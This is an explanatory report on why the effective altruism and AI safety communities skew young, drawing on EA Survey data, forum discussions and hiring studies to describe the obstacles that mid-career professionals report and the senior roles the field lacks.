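# The youth of effective altruism and AI safety, and the exclusion that mid-career professionals report

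## How young the community is, and why

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them through donations, careers and research. It began roughly fifteen years ago in Oxford, largely among students. Its members work on global poverty, animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. The AI safety field, which partly grew out of EA, consists of the organisations and people working to reduce severe risks from AI through technical research, policy and supporting work.

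Four organisations are most relevant to the community's age. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, supports local and university groups, and credits the movement with helping to establish AI safety as a field. 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, gives advice on high-impact careers. High Impact Professionals (HIP), founded in 2021, tries to help people already in work do more good with their money, time and skills. MATS is a fixed-term research fellowship that trains newer AI safety researchers by matching them with established mentors.

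EA and AI safety only partly overlap. The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents how the movement should divide its resources, and they gave AI risk the second-largest share, after global health and poverty. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 1,850 people answered the questions on priorities. Older respondents leaned towards present-day causes such as poverty, and younger ones towards existential risk and the long-term future. If that pattern carries over into careers, the EAs who go into AI safety are probably younger than EAs as a whole.

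### The ages

Nearly everything known about EA's age structure comes from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The first survey was in 2014.

| Survey year | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27.4 | 25 |
| 2015 | 28.4 | 26 |
| 2017 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2018 | 31.0 | 28 |
| 2019 | 30.7 | 28 |
| 2020 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2022 | 30.6 | 29 |
| 2024 | 32.4 | 31 |

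(David Moss, who co-wrote the 2024 results, gave that year's mean as 22.4 in a forum comment. This is evidently a slip for 32.4.)

The median age rose by six years over a decade. If no one had joined or left, it would have risen by ten, so newcomers have kept the median down. Half of the 2024 respondents first got involved at 24 or younger, and the mean age at first involvement was 26.7. Both figures are above the age of a typical undergraduate.

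In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 82% of respondents were 34 or younger, and the number of respondents dropped very sharply from about age 35. People over 34 were scarcer in the sample than women or non-white respondents, the two groups more often mentioned in discussions of EA's diversity. Still, the typical member is a few years into working life. Undergraduates made up only 9.4% of respondents in 2024, well down from 2020, and students of every kind made up 23%.

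Conference attendees are similarly young, though people tend to underestimate their age. After walking the halls of EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2025, Bar (2025) estimated in *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* that the average age was in the mid-20s, and wrote that even people in their mid to late 40s were rare. One of the organisers replied that respondents to the feedback survey had a mean age of 30 and a median of 29. Admissions do not seem to be screening out older applicants, since the organisers of an earlier set of EA Global conferences reported a median age of 28.2 for attendees and 26.1 for rejected applicants.

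All these figures come from people who chose to fill in a survey. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, down by more than a third from 2022. Of these, 29% came through a direct email, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and just under 15% through the blog Astral Codex Ten. There is no register of EA's members to compare them with, so no one can say how representative they are. Rethink Priorities suspects that loosely attached people answer less often, and it has also found that the least engaged respondents are considerably older than the rest. If both are true, the survey understates the age of everyone with some tie to EA, but is more accurate for the core who attend events and take jobs. The core is arguably the right group to measure when asking who feels at home in the community.

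There is much less evidence on the ages of AI safety workers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports demographic and other data from about 125 alignment researchers, but it is a single survey at one point in time and leaves out the policy and operations staff who make up much of the field. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, but its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* tracks gender and race, not age. The ages of people in EA therefore have to serve as a proxy for those of people in AI safety, but the proxy is rough because many people in the field never passed through EA.

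### Outreach, cohorts and attrition

There are three proposed explanations for why EA's members are so young. Recruiters may have aimed at students, the movement may be too new to have many older veterans, or older people may join less readily or leave sooner than younger ones. The difference matters in practice because the movement will age on its own if it is merely new, but not if it is losing its older members.

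Moss, replying to Bar, argued that people overstate how much student recruitment explains the community's youth, since outreach such as university groups accounts for only a small minority of recruits. The 2024 survey supports him on how people first hear of EA. About 18% heard of it from someone they knew, 16% from 80,000 Hours, 13% from something they read, such as a book or a blog, and 8% from local and university groups combined. Moss and a colleague also coded 1,196 free-text answers by the kind of outreach involved. Active promotion, which covers advertisements, groups, talks and podcast appearances, accounted for 31% of cases. In another 24%, people came across something EAs had made that wasn't actively promoted to them, and 45% involved no outreach at all. Even if all the active promotion had targeted students, it would explain less than a third of first encounters.

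In Rethink Priorities' polling of the general public, people aged 25 to 44 were more likely to have heard of EA than those aged 18 to 24. The estimates are shaky because very few people of any age had heard of it, but they don't suggest that only young people hear about EA.

This defence has two gaps. First, as David Reinstein, a 48-year-old, commented on the same post, many people get into EA through a university group even if they first heard of it elsewhere. In the 2024 survey, 31% of respondents, and 40.5% of the highly engaged, said an EA group had been important for getting involved. (These figures include city groups, so the university share is lower by an unknown amount.) Second, channels other than student outreach can also favour the young. Of the respondents, 59% named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, and Successif, an organisation that advises mid-career and senior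 professionals, says that 80,000 Hours' materials cater mostly to young people. Personal contacts may have a similar effect, since people in their twenties mostly know other people in their twenties. Moss's evidence makes it unlikely that closing the university groups would change EA's age profile much, but it does not show that recruitment as a whole is neutral as to age.

The cohort explanation is partly arithmetic. University groups have existed for little more than a decade, so someone who joined one as a student in the early years is now in their thirties. On this view, most of the missing 50-year-olds had already left university when EA appeared, and the community will have more older members as its current ones age. The steady rise in the median age fits this explanation. But the movement's newness explains only why there are few older veterans, not why there are so few older newcomers.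 A 45-year-old could have joined in any year since the start, yet half of all members were 24 or younger when they joined.

That leaves differences in who joins and who stays. Reinstein lists several possible causes, including that people with children find it harder to make large donations or accept lower pay, that EA places little value on seniority, and that subjects such as AI safety are new to people who trained decades ago. Older people also report feeling out of place, which could be another cause. It is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from people not joining and how much from people leaving, because a survey reaches only those who are still around.

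People who got involved in EA recently report having been older when they joined (about 28 on average) than those who got involved in the early years (about 25). This may be because EA has begun to attract older people. It could also be due to attrition, as Rethink Priorities noted in 2020, if people who join when older are more likely to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that EA recruits eight people aged 24 and two aged 40 every year. Each new cohort has a mean joining age of 27.2. If the two older recruits leave over the next ten years and the eight younger ones stay, the remaining members will report a mean joining age of 24. A survey would then show a higher joining age among recent recruits even though recruitment had not changed.

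One comparison controls for attrition by looking at people who had been involved for the same length of time. Their median starting age was 27 for those who joined in 2018, 25 for 2019 and 24 for 2020. Newcomers were therefore getting younger in those years, although the raw comparison between cohorts suggested they were getting older. Attrition among older members probably explains some of that apparent rise. EA may have drawn in older people since 2020, but the survey's median age at first involvement was 24 in both 2020 and 2024.

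### Whether to recruit students

Student outreach may be only part of the reason EA's members are young, but it is the part that organisations can most directly change. Forum users have argued for years about whether they should.

People who favour recruiting students argue that students are more flexible. An undergraduate can switch from biology to economics in a term, which a 40-year-old biologist almost never does. If some important careers need rare skills, it may be easier to persuade people before they specialise than to find someone who already has those skills. Students are also easy to reach. A dozen posters and a message to a few group chats will get the attention of much of a university, but a city's 60-year-olds don't gather in any comparable place. Some defenders add that most projects need only a few senior managers, and that a movement gains influence as its young recruits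 advance in their careers.

Critics reply that students will need years to develop the skills to manage people and run larger organisations, and some will lose interest before they do. Meanwhile, many people want guidance and few can give it, a shortage that AI safety organisations also report. The critics also think the flexibility argument misdescribes what they are asking for, because an experienced finance director or policy official would only need to change employer, not profession. On the shortage of mentors, defenders answer that the scarce knowledge is often specific to EA or AI alignment, and a bright 23-year-old may learn it as fast as a 50-year-old. That seems right for research judgement in a new field, but much less so for management.

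Another argument for recruiting young people is that they have more working years left. A 57-year-old forum commenter described this argument in order to dispute it. If both retire at 70, someone recruited at 20 has 50 years to contribute and someone recruited at 60 has 10, so the younger recruit appears to contribute five times as much for the same recruiting effort.

The sum assumes that a year of work in the 2060s counts for as much as a year of work now. Many people in AI safety would disagree, because they expect the decisive period to come much sooner. If only work done within the next *H* years matters, the ratio becomes min(50, *H*) / min(10, *H*). With a horizon of 50 years it is still 5, and with 20 years it falls to 2. With ten years it is 1, so the younger recruit has no advantage. If the 20-year-old also needs five years of study and training before being much use, only five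 of those ten years are productive, half as many as the older recruit has.

Attrition can do similar damage even if horizons are not short. The same commenter suggested that a 20-year-old may be keen for a couple of years and then move on, while someone who changes course at 60, despite professional disincentives, is more likely to stick with it. For illustration, if one in ten young recruits leaves each year, the expected contribution over a 50-year career is about 10 years. If one in fifty older recruits leaves each year, the expected contribution over 10 years is about 9. No one has published the actual rates, and the limited survey evidence hints that older members are more likely to leave, which would weaken this argument.

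None of this accounts for the cost of recruitment. One critic of the focus on students granted, for the sake of argument, that students are ten times as likely as professionals to get involved. If so, then over ten years, with no training period and no attrition, each experienced recruit would have to achieve ten times as much per year as a student to justify the same outreach budget. That is conceivable for someone who fills a vacant director's post, but not for an additional junior researcher who happens to be 45. The dispute over age therefore depends largely on which jobs are going unfilled.

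### What the Centre for Effective Altruism decided

For some years, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explicitly favoured students. *CEA's plans for 2020* described the organisation as best placed to recruit students and young professionals. CEA welcomed mid-career people but considered other projects, including 80,000 Hours, better suited to recruit them. Given what Successif says about 80,000 Hours' materials, this division may have left no one specifically recruiting mid-career people. *CEA's plans for 2021* ruled out work on reaching mid-career professionals.

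The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Things CEA is not doing*, posted on 13 January 2021 and updated that October, is the fullest statement and the closest to what critics still object to. CEA said it would try to keep experienced people who were already highly engaged, but had no plans to "recruit more mid- or late-career people." The sentence is milder in context, because it appears in a list of useful things that CEA lacked the resources to do, alongside fundraising and career advice, and CEA invited others to take them on.

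The statement no longer fairly describes what CEA does. *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025) put growth of the whole community at the centre of CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026. In 2025 CEA launched a free four-day online course, *Make your high-impact career pivot*, for "accomplished professionals", most of them mid-career with at least five years' experience. According to CEA's 2026 job advertisement *Career Bootcamp Lead*, the first public launch drew 713 applications, and six cohorts produced 137 graduates in the first year. CEA scheduled two more rounds for October 2026.

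Students remain a priority, though. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained that it had prioritized its pilot university groups for the talent they attract, even where they added few people to the headline numbers. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 235 people graduated from those groups' introductory fellowships in 2025, up from 113 in 2024.

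## What puts experienced professionals off

People who come to EA or AI safety in mid-career mostly follow the same route as everyone else. They go to an event or take an introductory course, look for career advice, try a fellowship or some volunteering, and then apply for jobs. Experienced people report problems at every step. Most of these reports are posts and comments on the EA Forum, and people with a complaint are more likely to post. The reports are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

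### The oldest person in the room

Patrick Gruban first heard of EA at 40. Ten years later, he wrote in a reply to Bar that he is usually the oldest person in his local group, and that many people his age don't feel very welcome among younger ones. He added that most of them see donating as their way to contribute, which gives them less reason to attend groups and conferences than someone planning a career.

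David Reinstein suggested in the same discussion that an age gap sustains itself, because people who see nobody like themselves are less likely to think they belong. Status may matter too. He compared the older newcomer to a junior professor who has to sit at the graduate students' table at an academic conference, and thought some would worry about their peers seeing them take direction from "a bunch of kids". He still thinks EA is probably right to give little weight to seniority and credentials.

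People can feel old in EA well before 50. One forum user reported that in their 30s they were generally the oldest person at EA gatherings. Another, in their 50s and partway through the introductory course, felt that members thought nobody had considered EA's questions before, which left little room for what a newcomer had learned over a lifetime.

Some older members report better experiences. Karen Singleton wrote that she had never felt judged for her age, though she could imagine others taking one look at the crowd of 20-somethings and deciding it wasn't for them. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on gergo's *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (2025), wrote that he had often met bias against older people in EA. Gruban replied that this didn't match his own experience. He'd had to learn how the community communicates, but he found that much like switching fields.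 Singleton and Gruban both stayed long enough to post on the forum, so they are probably more at ease than the average older newcomer.

In a forum comment, Nina Friedrich, executive director of High Impact Professionals, listed the barriers as isolation in one's altruistic goals, lack of time and structure, uncertainty about the options, trouble staying motivated and accountable, and difficulty finding concrete next steps. She did not list age or student culture, and a 30-year-old with a demanding job could have every one of these problems. In its founding announcement, the organisation did call EA insular and said that working professionals often have to find their own way, but it was writing about EA's weak ties to the private sector and about people who meant to stay in their jobs.

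A separate complaint is that members give outside experience little credit. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told them former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The worker argued that public health staff, like people in start-ups, constantly have to design responses to new problems with too little information and money. Gruban has heard from professionals whom an organisation invited to apply and then sent back to the first stage. Others told him that, once they had joined, their expertise counted for little and their leaders had almost no leadership experience. He works at Successif, which advises people in this position, so he hears more of these stories than most.

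### Advice, fellowships and money

Individual cases give some support to Successif's view that 80,000 Hours writes mostly for young people. One woman with about 20 years' experience spent tens of hours on the site, found its career guide overwhelming, and applied for one-to-one advice to help her through the rest. 80,000 Hours turned her down. She then applied unsuccessfully for about ten jobs at EA organisations, and volunteered for about two years at a charity outside EA. Later, during HIP's career programme, she asked eleven participants whether finding a way into EA takes a lot of time and effort, and seven agreed that it does.

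80,000 Hours' advice can still be useful to older readers. Martyna Tomaszewska, a senior user-experience designer, asked in *We need 40,000h or maybe even 20,000h* for an equivalent service for people with half a career or less ahead of them. One mid-career commenter called it a misconception that 80,000 Hours is only for students, and said an advising call had put them in touch with others whom EA organisations had recently hired mid-career. Getting the call may be the greater difficulty. Peter Drotos, who works in hardware, found that he was expected to have a good deal of prior knowledge for 80,000 Hours advising and the locally run EAGx conferences, just when he was trying to acquire it.

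Fellowships raise harder practical problems. The Generator Residency, which began in 2026, prepares people for "generalist" jobs, the field's label for work in operations, management and running programmes. The residency lasts three months, takes place in Berkeley and is for early-career people, according to the event page for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel held by the course provider BlueDot Impact in May 2026. A student organiser recalled in *On revolutionary love in AI safety* that many of the panel's attendees were in mid-career, that many had just been rejected by the residency, and that they grew frustrated in the chat. Panellists advised them to produce work that others could easily assess and to show that they took existential risk seriously. The student pointed out that this advice may help one applicant beat another but doesn't explain why a field short of people rejects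 so many.

In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, one MATS fellow recalled applying to every open fellowship, resigning the Monday after MATS said yes, and giving the landlady six weeks' notice before leaving South Africa. It worked out very well, but someone with school-age children could hardly have done the same. Devon Fritz, a co-founder of HIP, replied to Tomaszewska that older people are often hard to place in specific jobs because they can't move or need a certain salary.

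Ana Cristina Iftode described her case on the forum after trying for a year and a half to move into higher-impact work. In a one-to-one consultation, an adviser had told her that if she really wanted a non-profit role in AI, she should lower her salary expectations and seek support from her family. She was 40, with two children, a mortgage and a nanny to pay. "I AM the family," she wrote. The advice might have suited someone in their twenties with parents to fall back on, and Iftode complained that the adviser had assumed she was in that position.

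Volunteering lets people stay where they are, but somebody still has to pay for their time. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, described six months of it. She took an introductory EA course, got two career advice calls and began volunteering for two organisations. She ran user research and redesigned an events page for one, and rebranded and rebuilt the whole site for the other. She also went to EA Global in London, took a short BlueDot course and redid her portfolio, while treating her paid work "like a side project". By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contract. Marais gives neither her age nor her years of experience, so her story is evidence about outsiders in general.

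### Applying for a job

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 interview study that followed an earlier article, *AI safety is maturing*. The study included 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals seriously trying to enter AI safety and seven with organisation leaders and talent practitioners. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career transition they had ever attempted.

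Most of the 18 came forward because of the earlier article, which had argued that the way in was unreliable, so their experiences may have been worse than usual. The interviewers did not separate those who had already succeeded from those still trying. They also interviewed no younger comparison group, so their findings don't show whether a 25-year-old would have had an easier time.

One senior interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests (sample tasks for applicants) totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. This person said a higher-level job in another industry would have demanded less. Another interviewee spent weeks on applications and tests, but the final interviewer was unfamiliar with their earlier submission. Seven of the professionals thought the field's hiring was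 conservative, and some described organisations that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong hire.

To employers, the problem looks like one of volume. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects post. A hiring manager could routinely pick out at least 20 people in a round who seemed ready to advance, and if there is one vacancy, at least 19 of them will be disappointed however good the process is. CVs are also becoming less informative. A recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs, and others complained of CVs that matched the job description too closely to be believable.

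Experienced candidates don't always do well in tests, either. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled by setting priorities well, being thorough and using independent judgement. This is a serious problem for the view that employers are simply overlooking talent. Gruban argues instead that timed trials reward fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, which is typically higher in the young, over knowledge built up later. Comparing test results with later job performance would help to settle which explanation is right. At least some tests do seem badly chosen, since one interviewee described a test of one skill set for a job whose description centred on another.

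In eight accounts, experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning how to assess skills in operations, communications or programme management. Some interviewers were early in their careers, and some relied heavily on AI-generated questions. Some organisations could not think of any way to use the skills of one candidate who had worked in digital products for about 15 years.

### Screening for familiarity

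Jackman (2026), in *500k mid-career professionals want to do more good with their careers*, adopted the phrase "EA capital" for what these applicants lack. Dom Jackman runs a platform for people leaving corporate jobs. His users have typically managed teams and budgets for years but don't know which organisations need them. Iftode wrote that the point matched her experience, because she was outside the networks and didn't speak the language fluently.

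In the 2026 study, five interviewees on the hiring side independently described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community: which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had been through and how fluently they used the vocabulary. One person who matches candidates to jobs had to screen for "taste", judgement and a unique online presence, none of which had an agreed definition. Nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. Another candidate was advised to show agency by building something, but couldn't find anyone to specify what would count.

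Much of this falls under what gergo, who blogs about building the AI safety field, calls "context", a working knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations and disagreements. The post lists dozens of things worth knowing, from books and podcasts to terms such as p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. It also describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at the funder Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round, and couldn't see why until attending an EA Global conference shortly afterwards.

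Employers have reasons to care about more than skill. A manager may not want to argue over strategy with a colleague who doubts that the risks are real. Dismissing someone is also risky because, according to gergo, funders may take it as a sign of bad management. One commenter on Marais said that a long history in the community predicts that a person won't leave as soon as a better-paid job comes along. Hiring a familiar person also saves time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited for his own team, as saying that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

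These reasons justify testing for commitment and understanding, but not necessarily the tests that organisations use. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety group, wants candidates to have thought about AI risk and fairly short timelines and to take both seriously, but he doesn't mind whether they know the in-group language, people or events. He thinks someone who understands that AI progress may be fast needn't know the phrase "takeoff speed". He warned that he might be in a minority.

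Attending conferences and retreats is a reasonable signal of commitment if committed people are more willing than others to make the effort. But the effort required also depends on circumstances. A retreat may take up one free weekend for a single 24-year-old, while a parent also has to arrange childcare. An employer who compares their attendance records will partly be measuring who has fewer obligations. At least three of the professionals in the 2026 study had left stable, well-paid jobs while responsible for their families. That is surely stronger evidence of commitment than attending a conference, but it won't help them if employers don't ask about it.

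Writing in public is another common signal. Marais had repeatedly heard that she should do it, but doubted that it was a good use of time for someone in a field like operations. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts. He thought the advice should be to demonstrate success at the work people want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. He conceded that success in a generalist role can be hard to demonstrate.

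### What applying costs

The 2026 study makes a simple estimate of the time applicants spend on one vacancy. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the person who gets the job accounts for only four of them. Even if 90% of the applications are low-effort AI output, the other 50 applicants spend 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

The four-hour figure is an assumption. People who drop out at the first stage may spend much less, and finalists can spend several times as much. Counting every hour spent on a failed application as lost also overstates the loss, because applicants can reuse material and may learn something. They would learn more if organisations told them why they had failed, and seven interviewees said that giving useful feedback was one of the field's biggest opportunities for improvement.

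Employers spend far less time on applications than applicants do. At four hours each, the 670 applicants for the special projects post would have spent 2,680 hours. One interviewee estimated that organisations spend 30 seconds on a CV, while an article cited by the study gives about five minutes per candidate. At those rates, a first reading of all 670 would take between 6 and 56 hours. Adding another essay question therefore creates much more work for applicants than for the organisation.

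Most of the professionals in the study reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. Drotos spent 5 to 15 hours a week for two years, or somewhere between 500 and 1,600 hours, and was still waiting for a first offer that met his own standard. Three people won transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven reached a point where the effort no longer felt sustainable. Five had turned to building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a new organisation, and three more were considering it. These groups may overlap, so the numbers can't be added up into a failure rate.

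### Age or competition

Many of these complaints would be familiar to younger applicants. For *Thank You For Your Time*, Michaels (2024) surveyed 91 people looking for high-impact jobs in August and September 2023, and interviewed 19 of them. About 70% of respondents were students, recent graduates or people with less than ten years' experience. Of the 84 who said how they felt about their search, 89% expressed negative feelings such as stress and hopelessness. Interviewees also complained of opaque decisions, missing feedback and work tests they could not afford to take time off for.

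Respondents named age as a barrier 11 times, less often than the need to switch fields (19), low confidence and similar psychological problems (15), or competition (13). Those answers split almost evenly between "too young" and "too old", though some didn't specify. So about five people thought they were too old, in a sample that included about 27 mid-career and senior professionals. Michaels collected no demographic data, which she later called a mistake, so she couldn't compare the experiences of different groups.

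People already involved in effective altruism also struggle to get hired. In *Applying to EA orgs*, a recruiter at the charity incubator Ambitious Impact recalled applying to 16 organisations and spending more than 100 hours before getting the job. The recruiter had already held four part-time EA roles and spent two years on the board of an EA organisation. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by the fellowship's organisers, says that acceptance rates below 5% are very common in AI safety. Screening for familiarity also affects groups other than older people. Wagner argues that "culture fit" in practice means fluency in certain forum threads, and that it shuts out Black applicants who did not grow up near the right universities and social circles.

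Some barriers do affect experienced people more. They are more likely to have dependants and a salary to lose. They may also be less likely to find a suitable vacancy, because senior jobs seem to be advertised less often. Conor Barnes, commenting on gergo's post, guessed that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement are made without a public advertisement, against about 20% of junior ones. One of Michaels's interviewees believed that being in EA circles at university was the way to get an EA job. It is usually too late for a 45-year-old outsider to join such a circle, though a 22-year-old may still have time.

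Direct prejudice is harder to establish. In the discussion under Marais, West wrote that he hesitates to put "senior" in a job title because many people read it as "old", so talented young people don't apply and untalented old people do. Brittany Miller thought this hinted at ageism. West, who has more than 20 years' experience, replied that he was not reluctant to hire older people and only wanted a word for skill that didn't also imply age.

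The clearest case of age itself counting against applicants is a prediction in gergo's post. For senior roles that need a lot of context, gergo expects hiring managers to choose a less experienced person who knows the field over an experienced one who might argue with them about which AI risks matter most. This is partly because managers will assume older people are harder to persuade, which gergo thinks is probably true on average. An open-minded 55-year-old could be rejected because of that assumption.

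## Which senior people AI safety needs

In AI safety, "senior" can describe a researcher who sets a team's direction, a manager of other people's research, a head of operations, a policy specialist or a grantmaker. Someone who has run a hospital's finances for 20 years could probably do some of these jobs within weeks, but would probably never be able to do others. The case for recruiting experienced outsiders therefore depends on the job.

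Employers mostly advertise for experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff, and 6% were open to people early in their careers. The jobs may require less experience than the titles suggest, since only 11 posts gave a minimum number of years, and the median minimum was four. A count of adverts can't show which posts are hard to fill.

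### Researchers who can supervise

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for researchers who can supervise others. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described many talented juniors and too few people to train them. Supervision gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and give most weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate.

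To illustrate this limit with invented numbers, suppose the field has 200 supervisors, each can supervise four juniors at a time, and a junior needs two years of supervision before working independently. The field can then take in 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 juniors a year. If 1,000 people finish a fellowship and want a junior research post, 600 will miss out, however good they are. Each additional supervisor creates two places a year. Choosing juniors who need only one year of supervision doubles the number of places, which helps explain why employers are so selective.

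The real number of graduates is higher. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring, and expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research fellowships in 2026. The number of people may be smaller if some complete more than one fellowship. Nobody has a good count of supervisors. Zurek also found that senior researchers were scarce, but relied heavily on MATS's publications, so this is not independent confirmation. MATS also has an interest in the subject, because it trains researchers and asks for donations. Still, a shortage of supervisors is an inconvenient finding for an organisation that trains junior researchers, which makes it more believable.

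Teichman's interviewees thought AI tools were making experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accept it and build something that has to be rewritten. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. These are impressions from late 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. Better agents may reduce the advantage of people who can check code, but knowing which experiments are worth running will probably stay valuable for longer.

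Whether outsiders could fill the gap depends on the kind of researcher needed. MATS sorts researchers into three types, which it defined in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) after 31 earlier interviews. Connectors link theory to experiments and open up new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but are best at managing people and projects or at communicating.

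| Type | Hiring from outside the field (2024 interviews) | Demand (late 2025 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it | Most technical organisations expect it to grow within two years |
| Iterator | Feasible, but can take six months or more of extra training | Strong now, but likely to fall as AI runs more of the experiments |
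| Amplifier | Often successful, even with people who know little about the field | Growing |

The scarcest supervisors are those with "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance. Years in another profession don't obviously teach this. Industry experience transfers better to engineering jobs at AI companies, where turning safety research into working products takes senior software skills. But the companies fill many of these jobs with their own engineers.

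Information security is more open. In Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), 49% of the 645 postings from AI companies called for it, although not all were for senior people.

### Research managers and operations leaders

Research managers are Amplifiers. At MATS they guide and coordinate fellows while a mentor supplies the scientific direction. Zurek says they are among the hardest people to find, and argues that a good one needn't be a great researcher. By taking over some of the planning and staff management, they could also let each supervisor take on more juniors. If each supervisor in the example could handle six instead of four, the field could take in 600 juniors a year instead of 400.

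On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building. The 2024 interviews help explain why they are in demand. Organisations with fewer than ten staff could usually rely on their founders' management skills, but those approaching 20 came to strongly need someone to manage people and projects.

Zurek divides operations into "hard" work, such as finance and law, for which organisations can usually hire outsiders, and "soft" work, such as running programmes and managing talent, for which they generally want someone who already knows the field. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are particularly scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, also put chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire, along with people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens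 who know about AI.

Promoting researchers looks like a poor way to fill these jobs. Of the 349 leadership jobs in Zurek's set of postings, 52% were labelled as needing management skills, 36% operations and 34% policy, but only 9% research. The job board labels only the main skills for each job, so some of the others may also require research knowledge. Many leadership jobs also never appear on the board.

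*New talent is coming to AI safety* followed interviews that the same team had held with employers about hiring generalists. The team approached about 20 organisations and obtained seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Four participants named personal connections as the most common way they hired, and all but one of the others implied it. Participants also described the field as young and short of people who knew how businesses and governments work. One said their colleagues were much younger on average than in any other sector they had worked in.

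But the shortage was uneven. A leader at a small research organisation had solved its latest operations problem through a referral and didn't consider hiring a major challenge. Another participant, who matches candidates to employers, said about half the roles they matched in a year were related to operations. The person with the most hiring experience thought the best sign of a good operations candidate was earlier work at a non-profit rather than in AI safety. That is encouraging for outsiders, but it is one person's view. Most participants worked in field-building or governance, and both interviewers were generalists trying to enter the field.

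Referrals can fill a post without bringing new people into the field. Ben West, discussing Marais's experience, said that asking people he trusts for names gets him skilled candidates but means he doesn't hire from outside his circle. Mark Aiken replied that if everyone does this, the same people just move between the same organisations.

### Policy specialists and grantmakers

Outside experience is most clearly valuable in policy. Teichman's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive, or how officials make policy. They thought people had to learn much of this by working in government. Fewer of the interviews covered governance, though, and Zurek found almost no public information on what policy organisations need. Some unpublished data pointed to a need for experienced political operators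 and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

A shortage of policy experience isn't necessarily a shortage of senior people, since the leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' questions thought one to three years of experience was plenty. Some government jobs also require a particular citizenship or security clearance, and much of the other work is in Washington or Brussels, so a veteran official from elsewhere may not be eligible or able to move.

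Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell says they often leave good opportunities unfunded because they are too busy. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants were on course to exceed $130 million in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024, and it was recruiting more grantmakers at every level of seniority.

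It is less clear that grantmakers have to be senior. 80,000 Hours says that people often move into grantmaking after becoming expert in a field. But Hazell took his post soon after graduate school, and his colleague Jake Mendel wrote that even junior grantmakers could help develop their organisation's technical strategy.

### How long it takes to learn the field

Several participants in the generalist study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most generalist jobs, while the judgement and contacts that senior jobs require take years to build. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned the necessary context in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

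Others set a similarly low bar. Several of 80,000 Hours' respondents said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough context for jobs outside technical research, if the candidate was talented or had one to three years' relevant experience. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers mostly wanted people who could lead work independently. They would accept a strong record from another field if the candidate had thought seriously about AI risk. BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course to people who lack context, so it is not a neutral source on how quickly they can acquire it.

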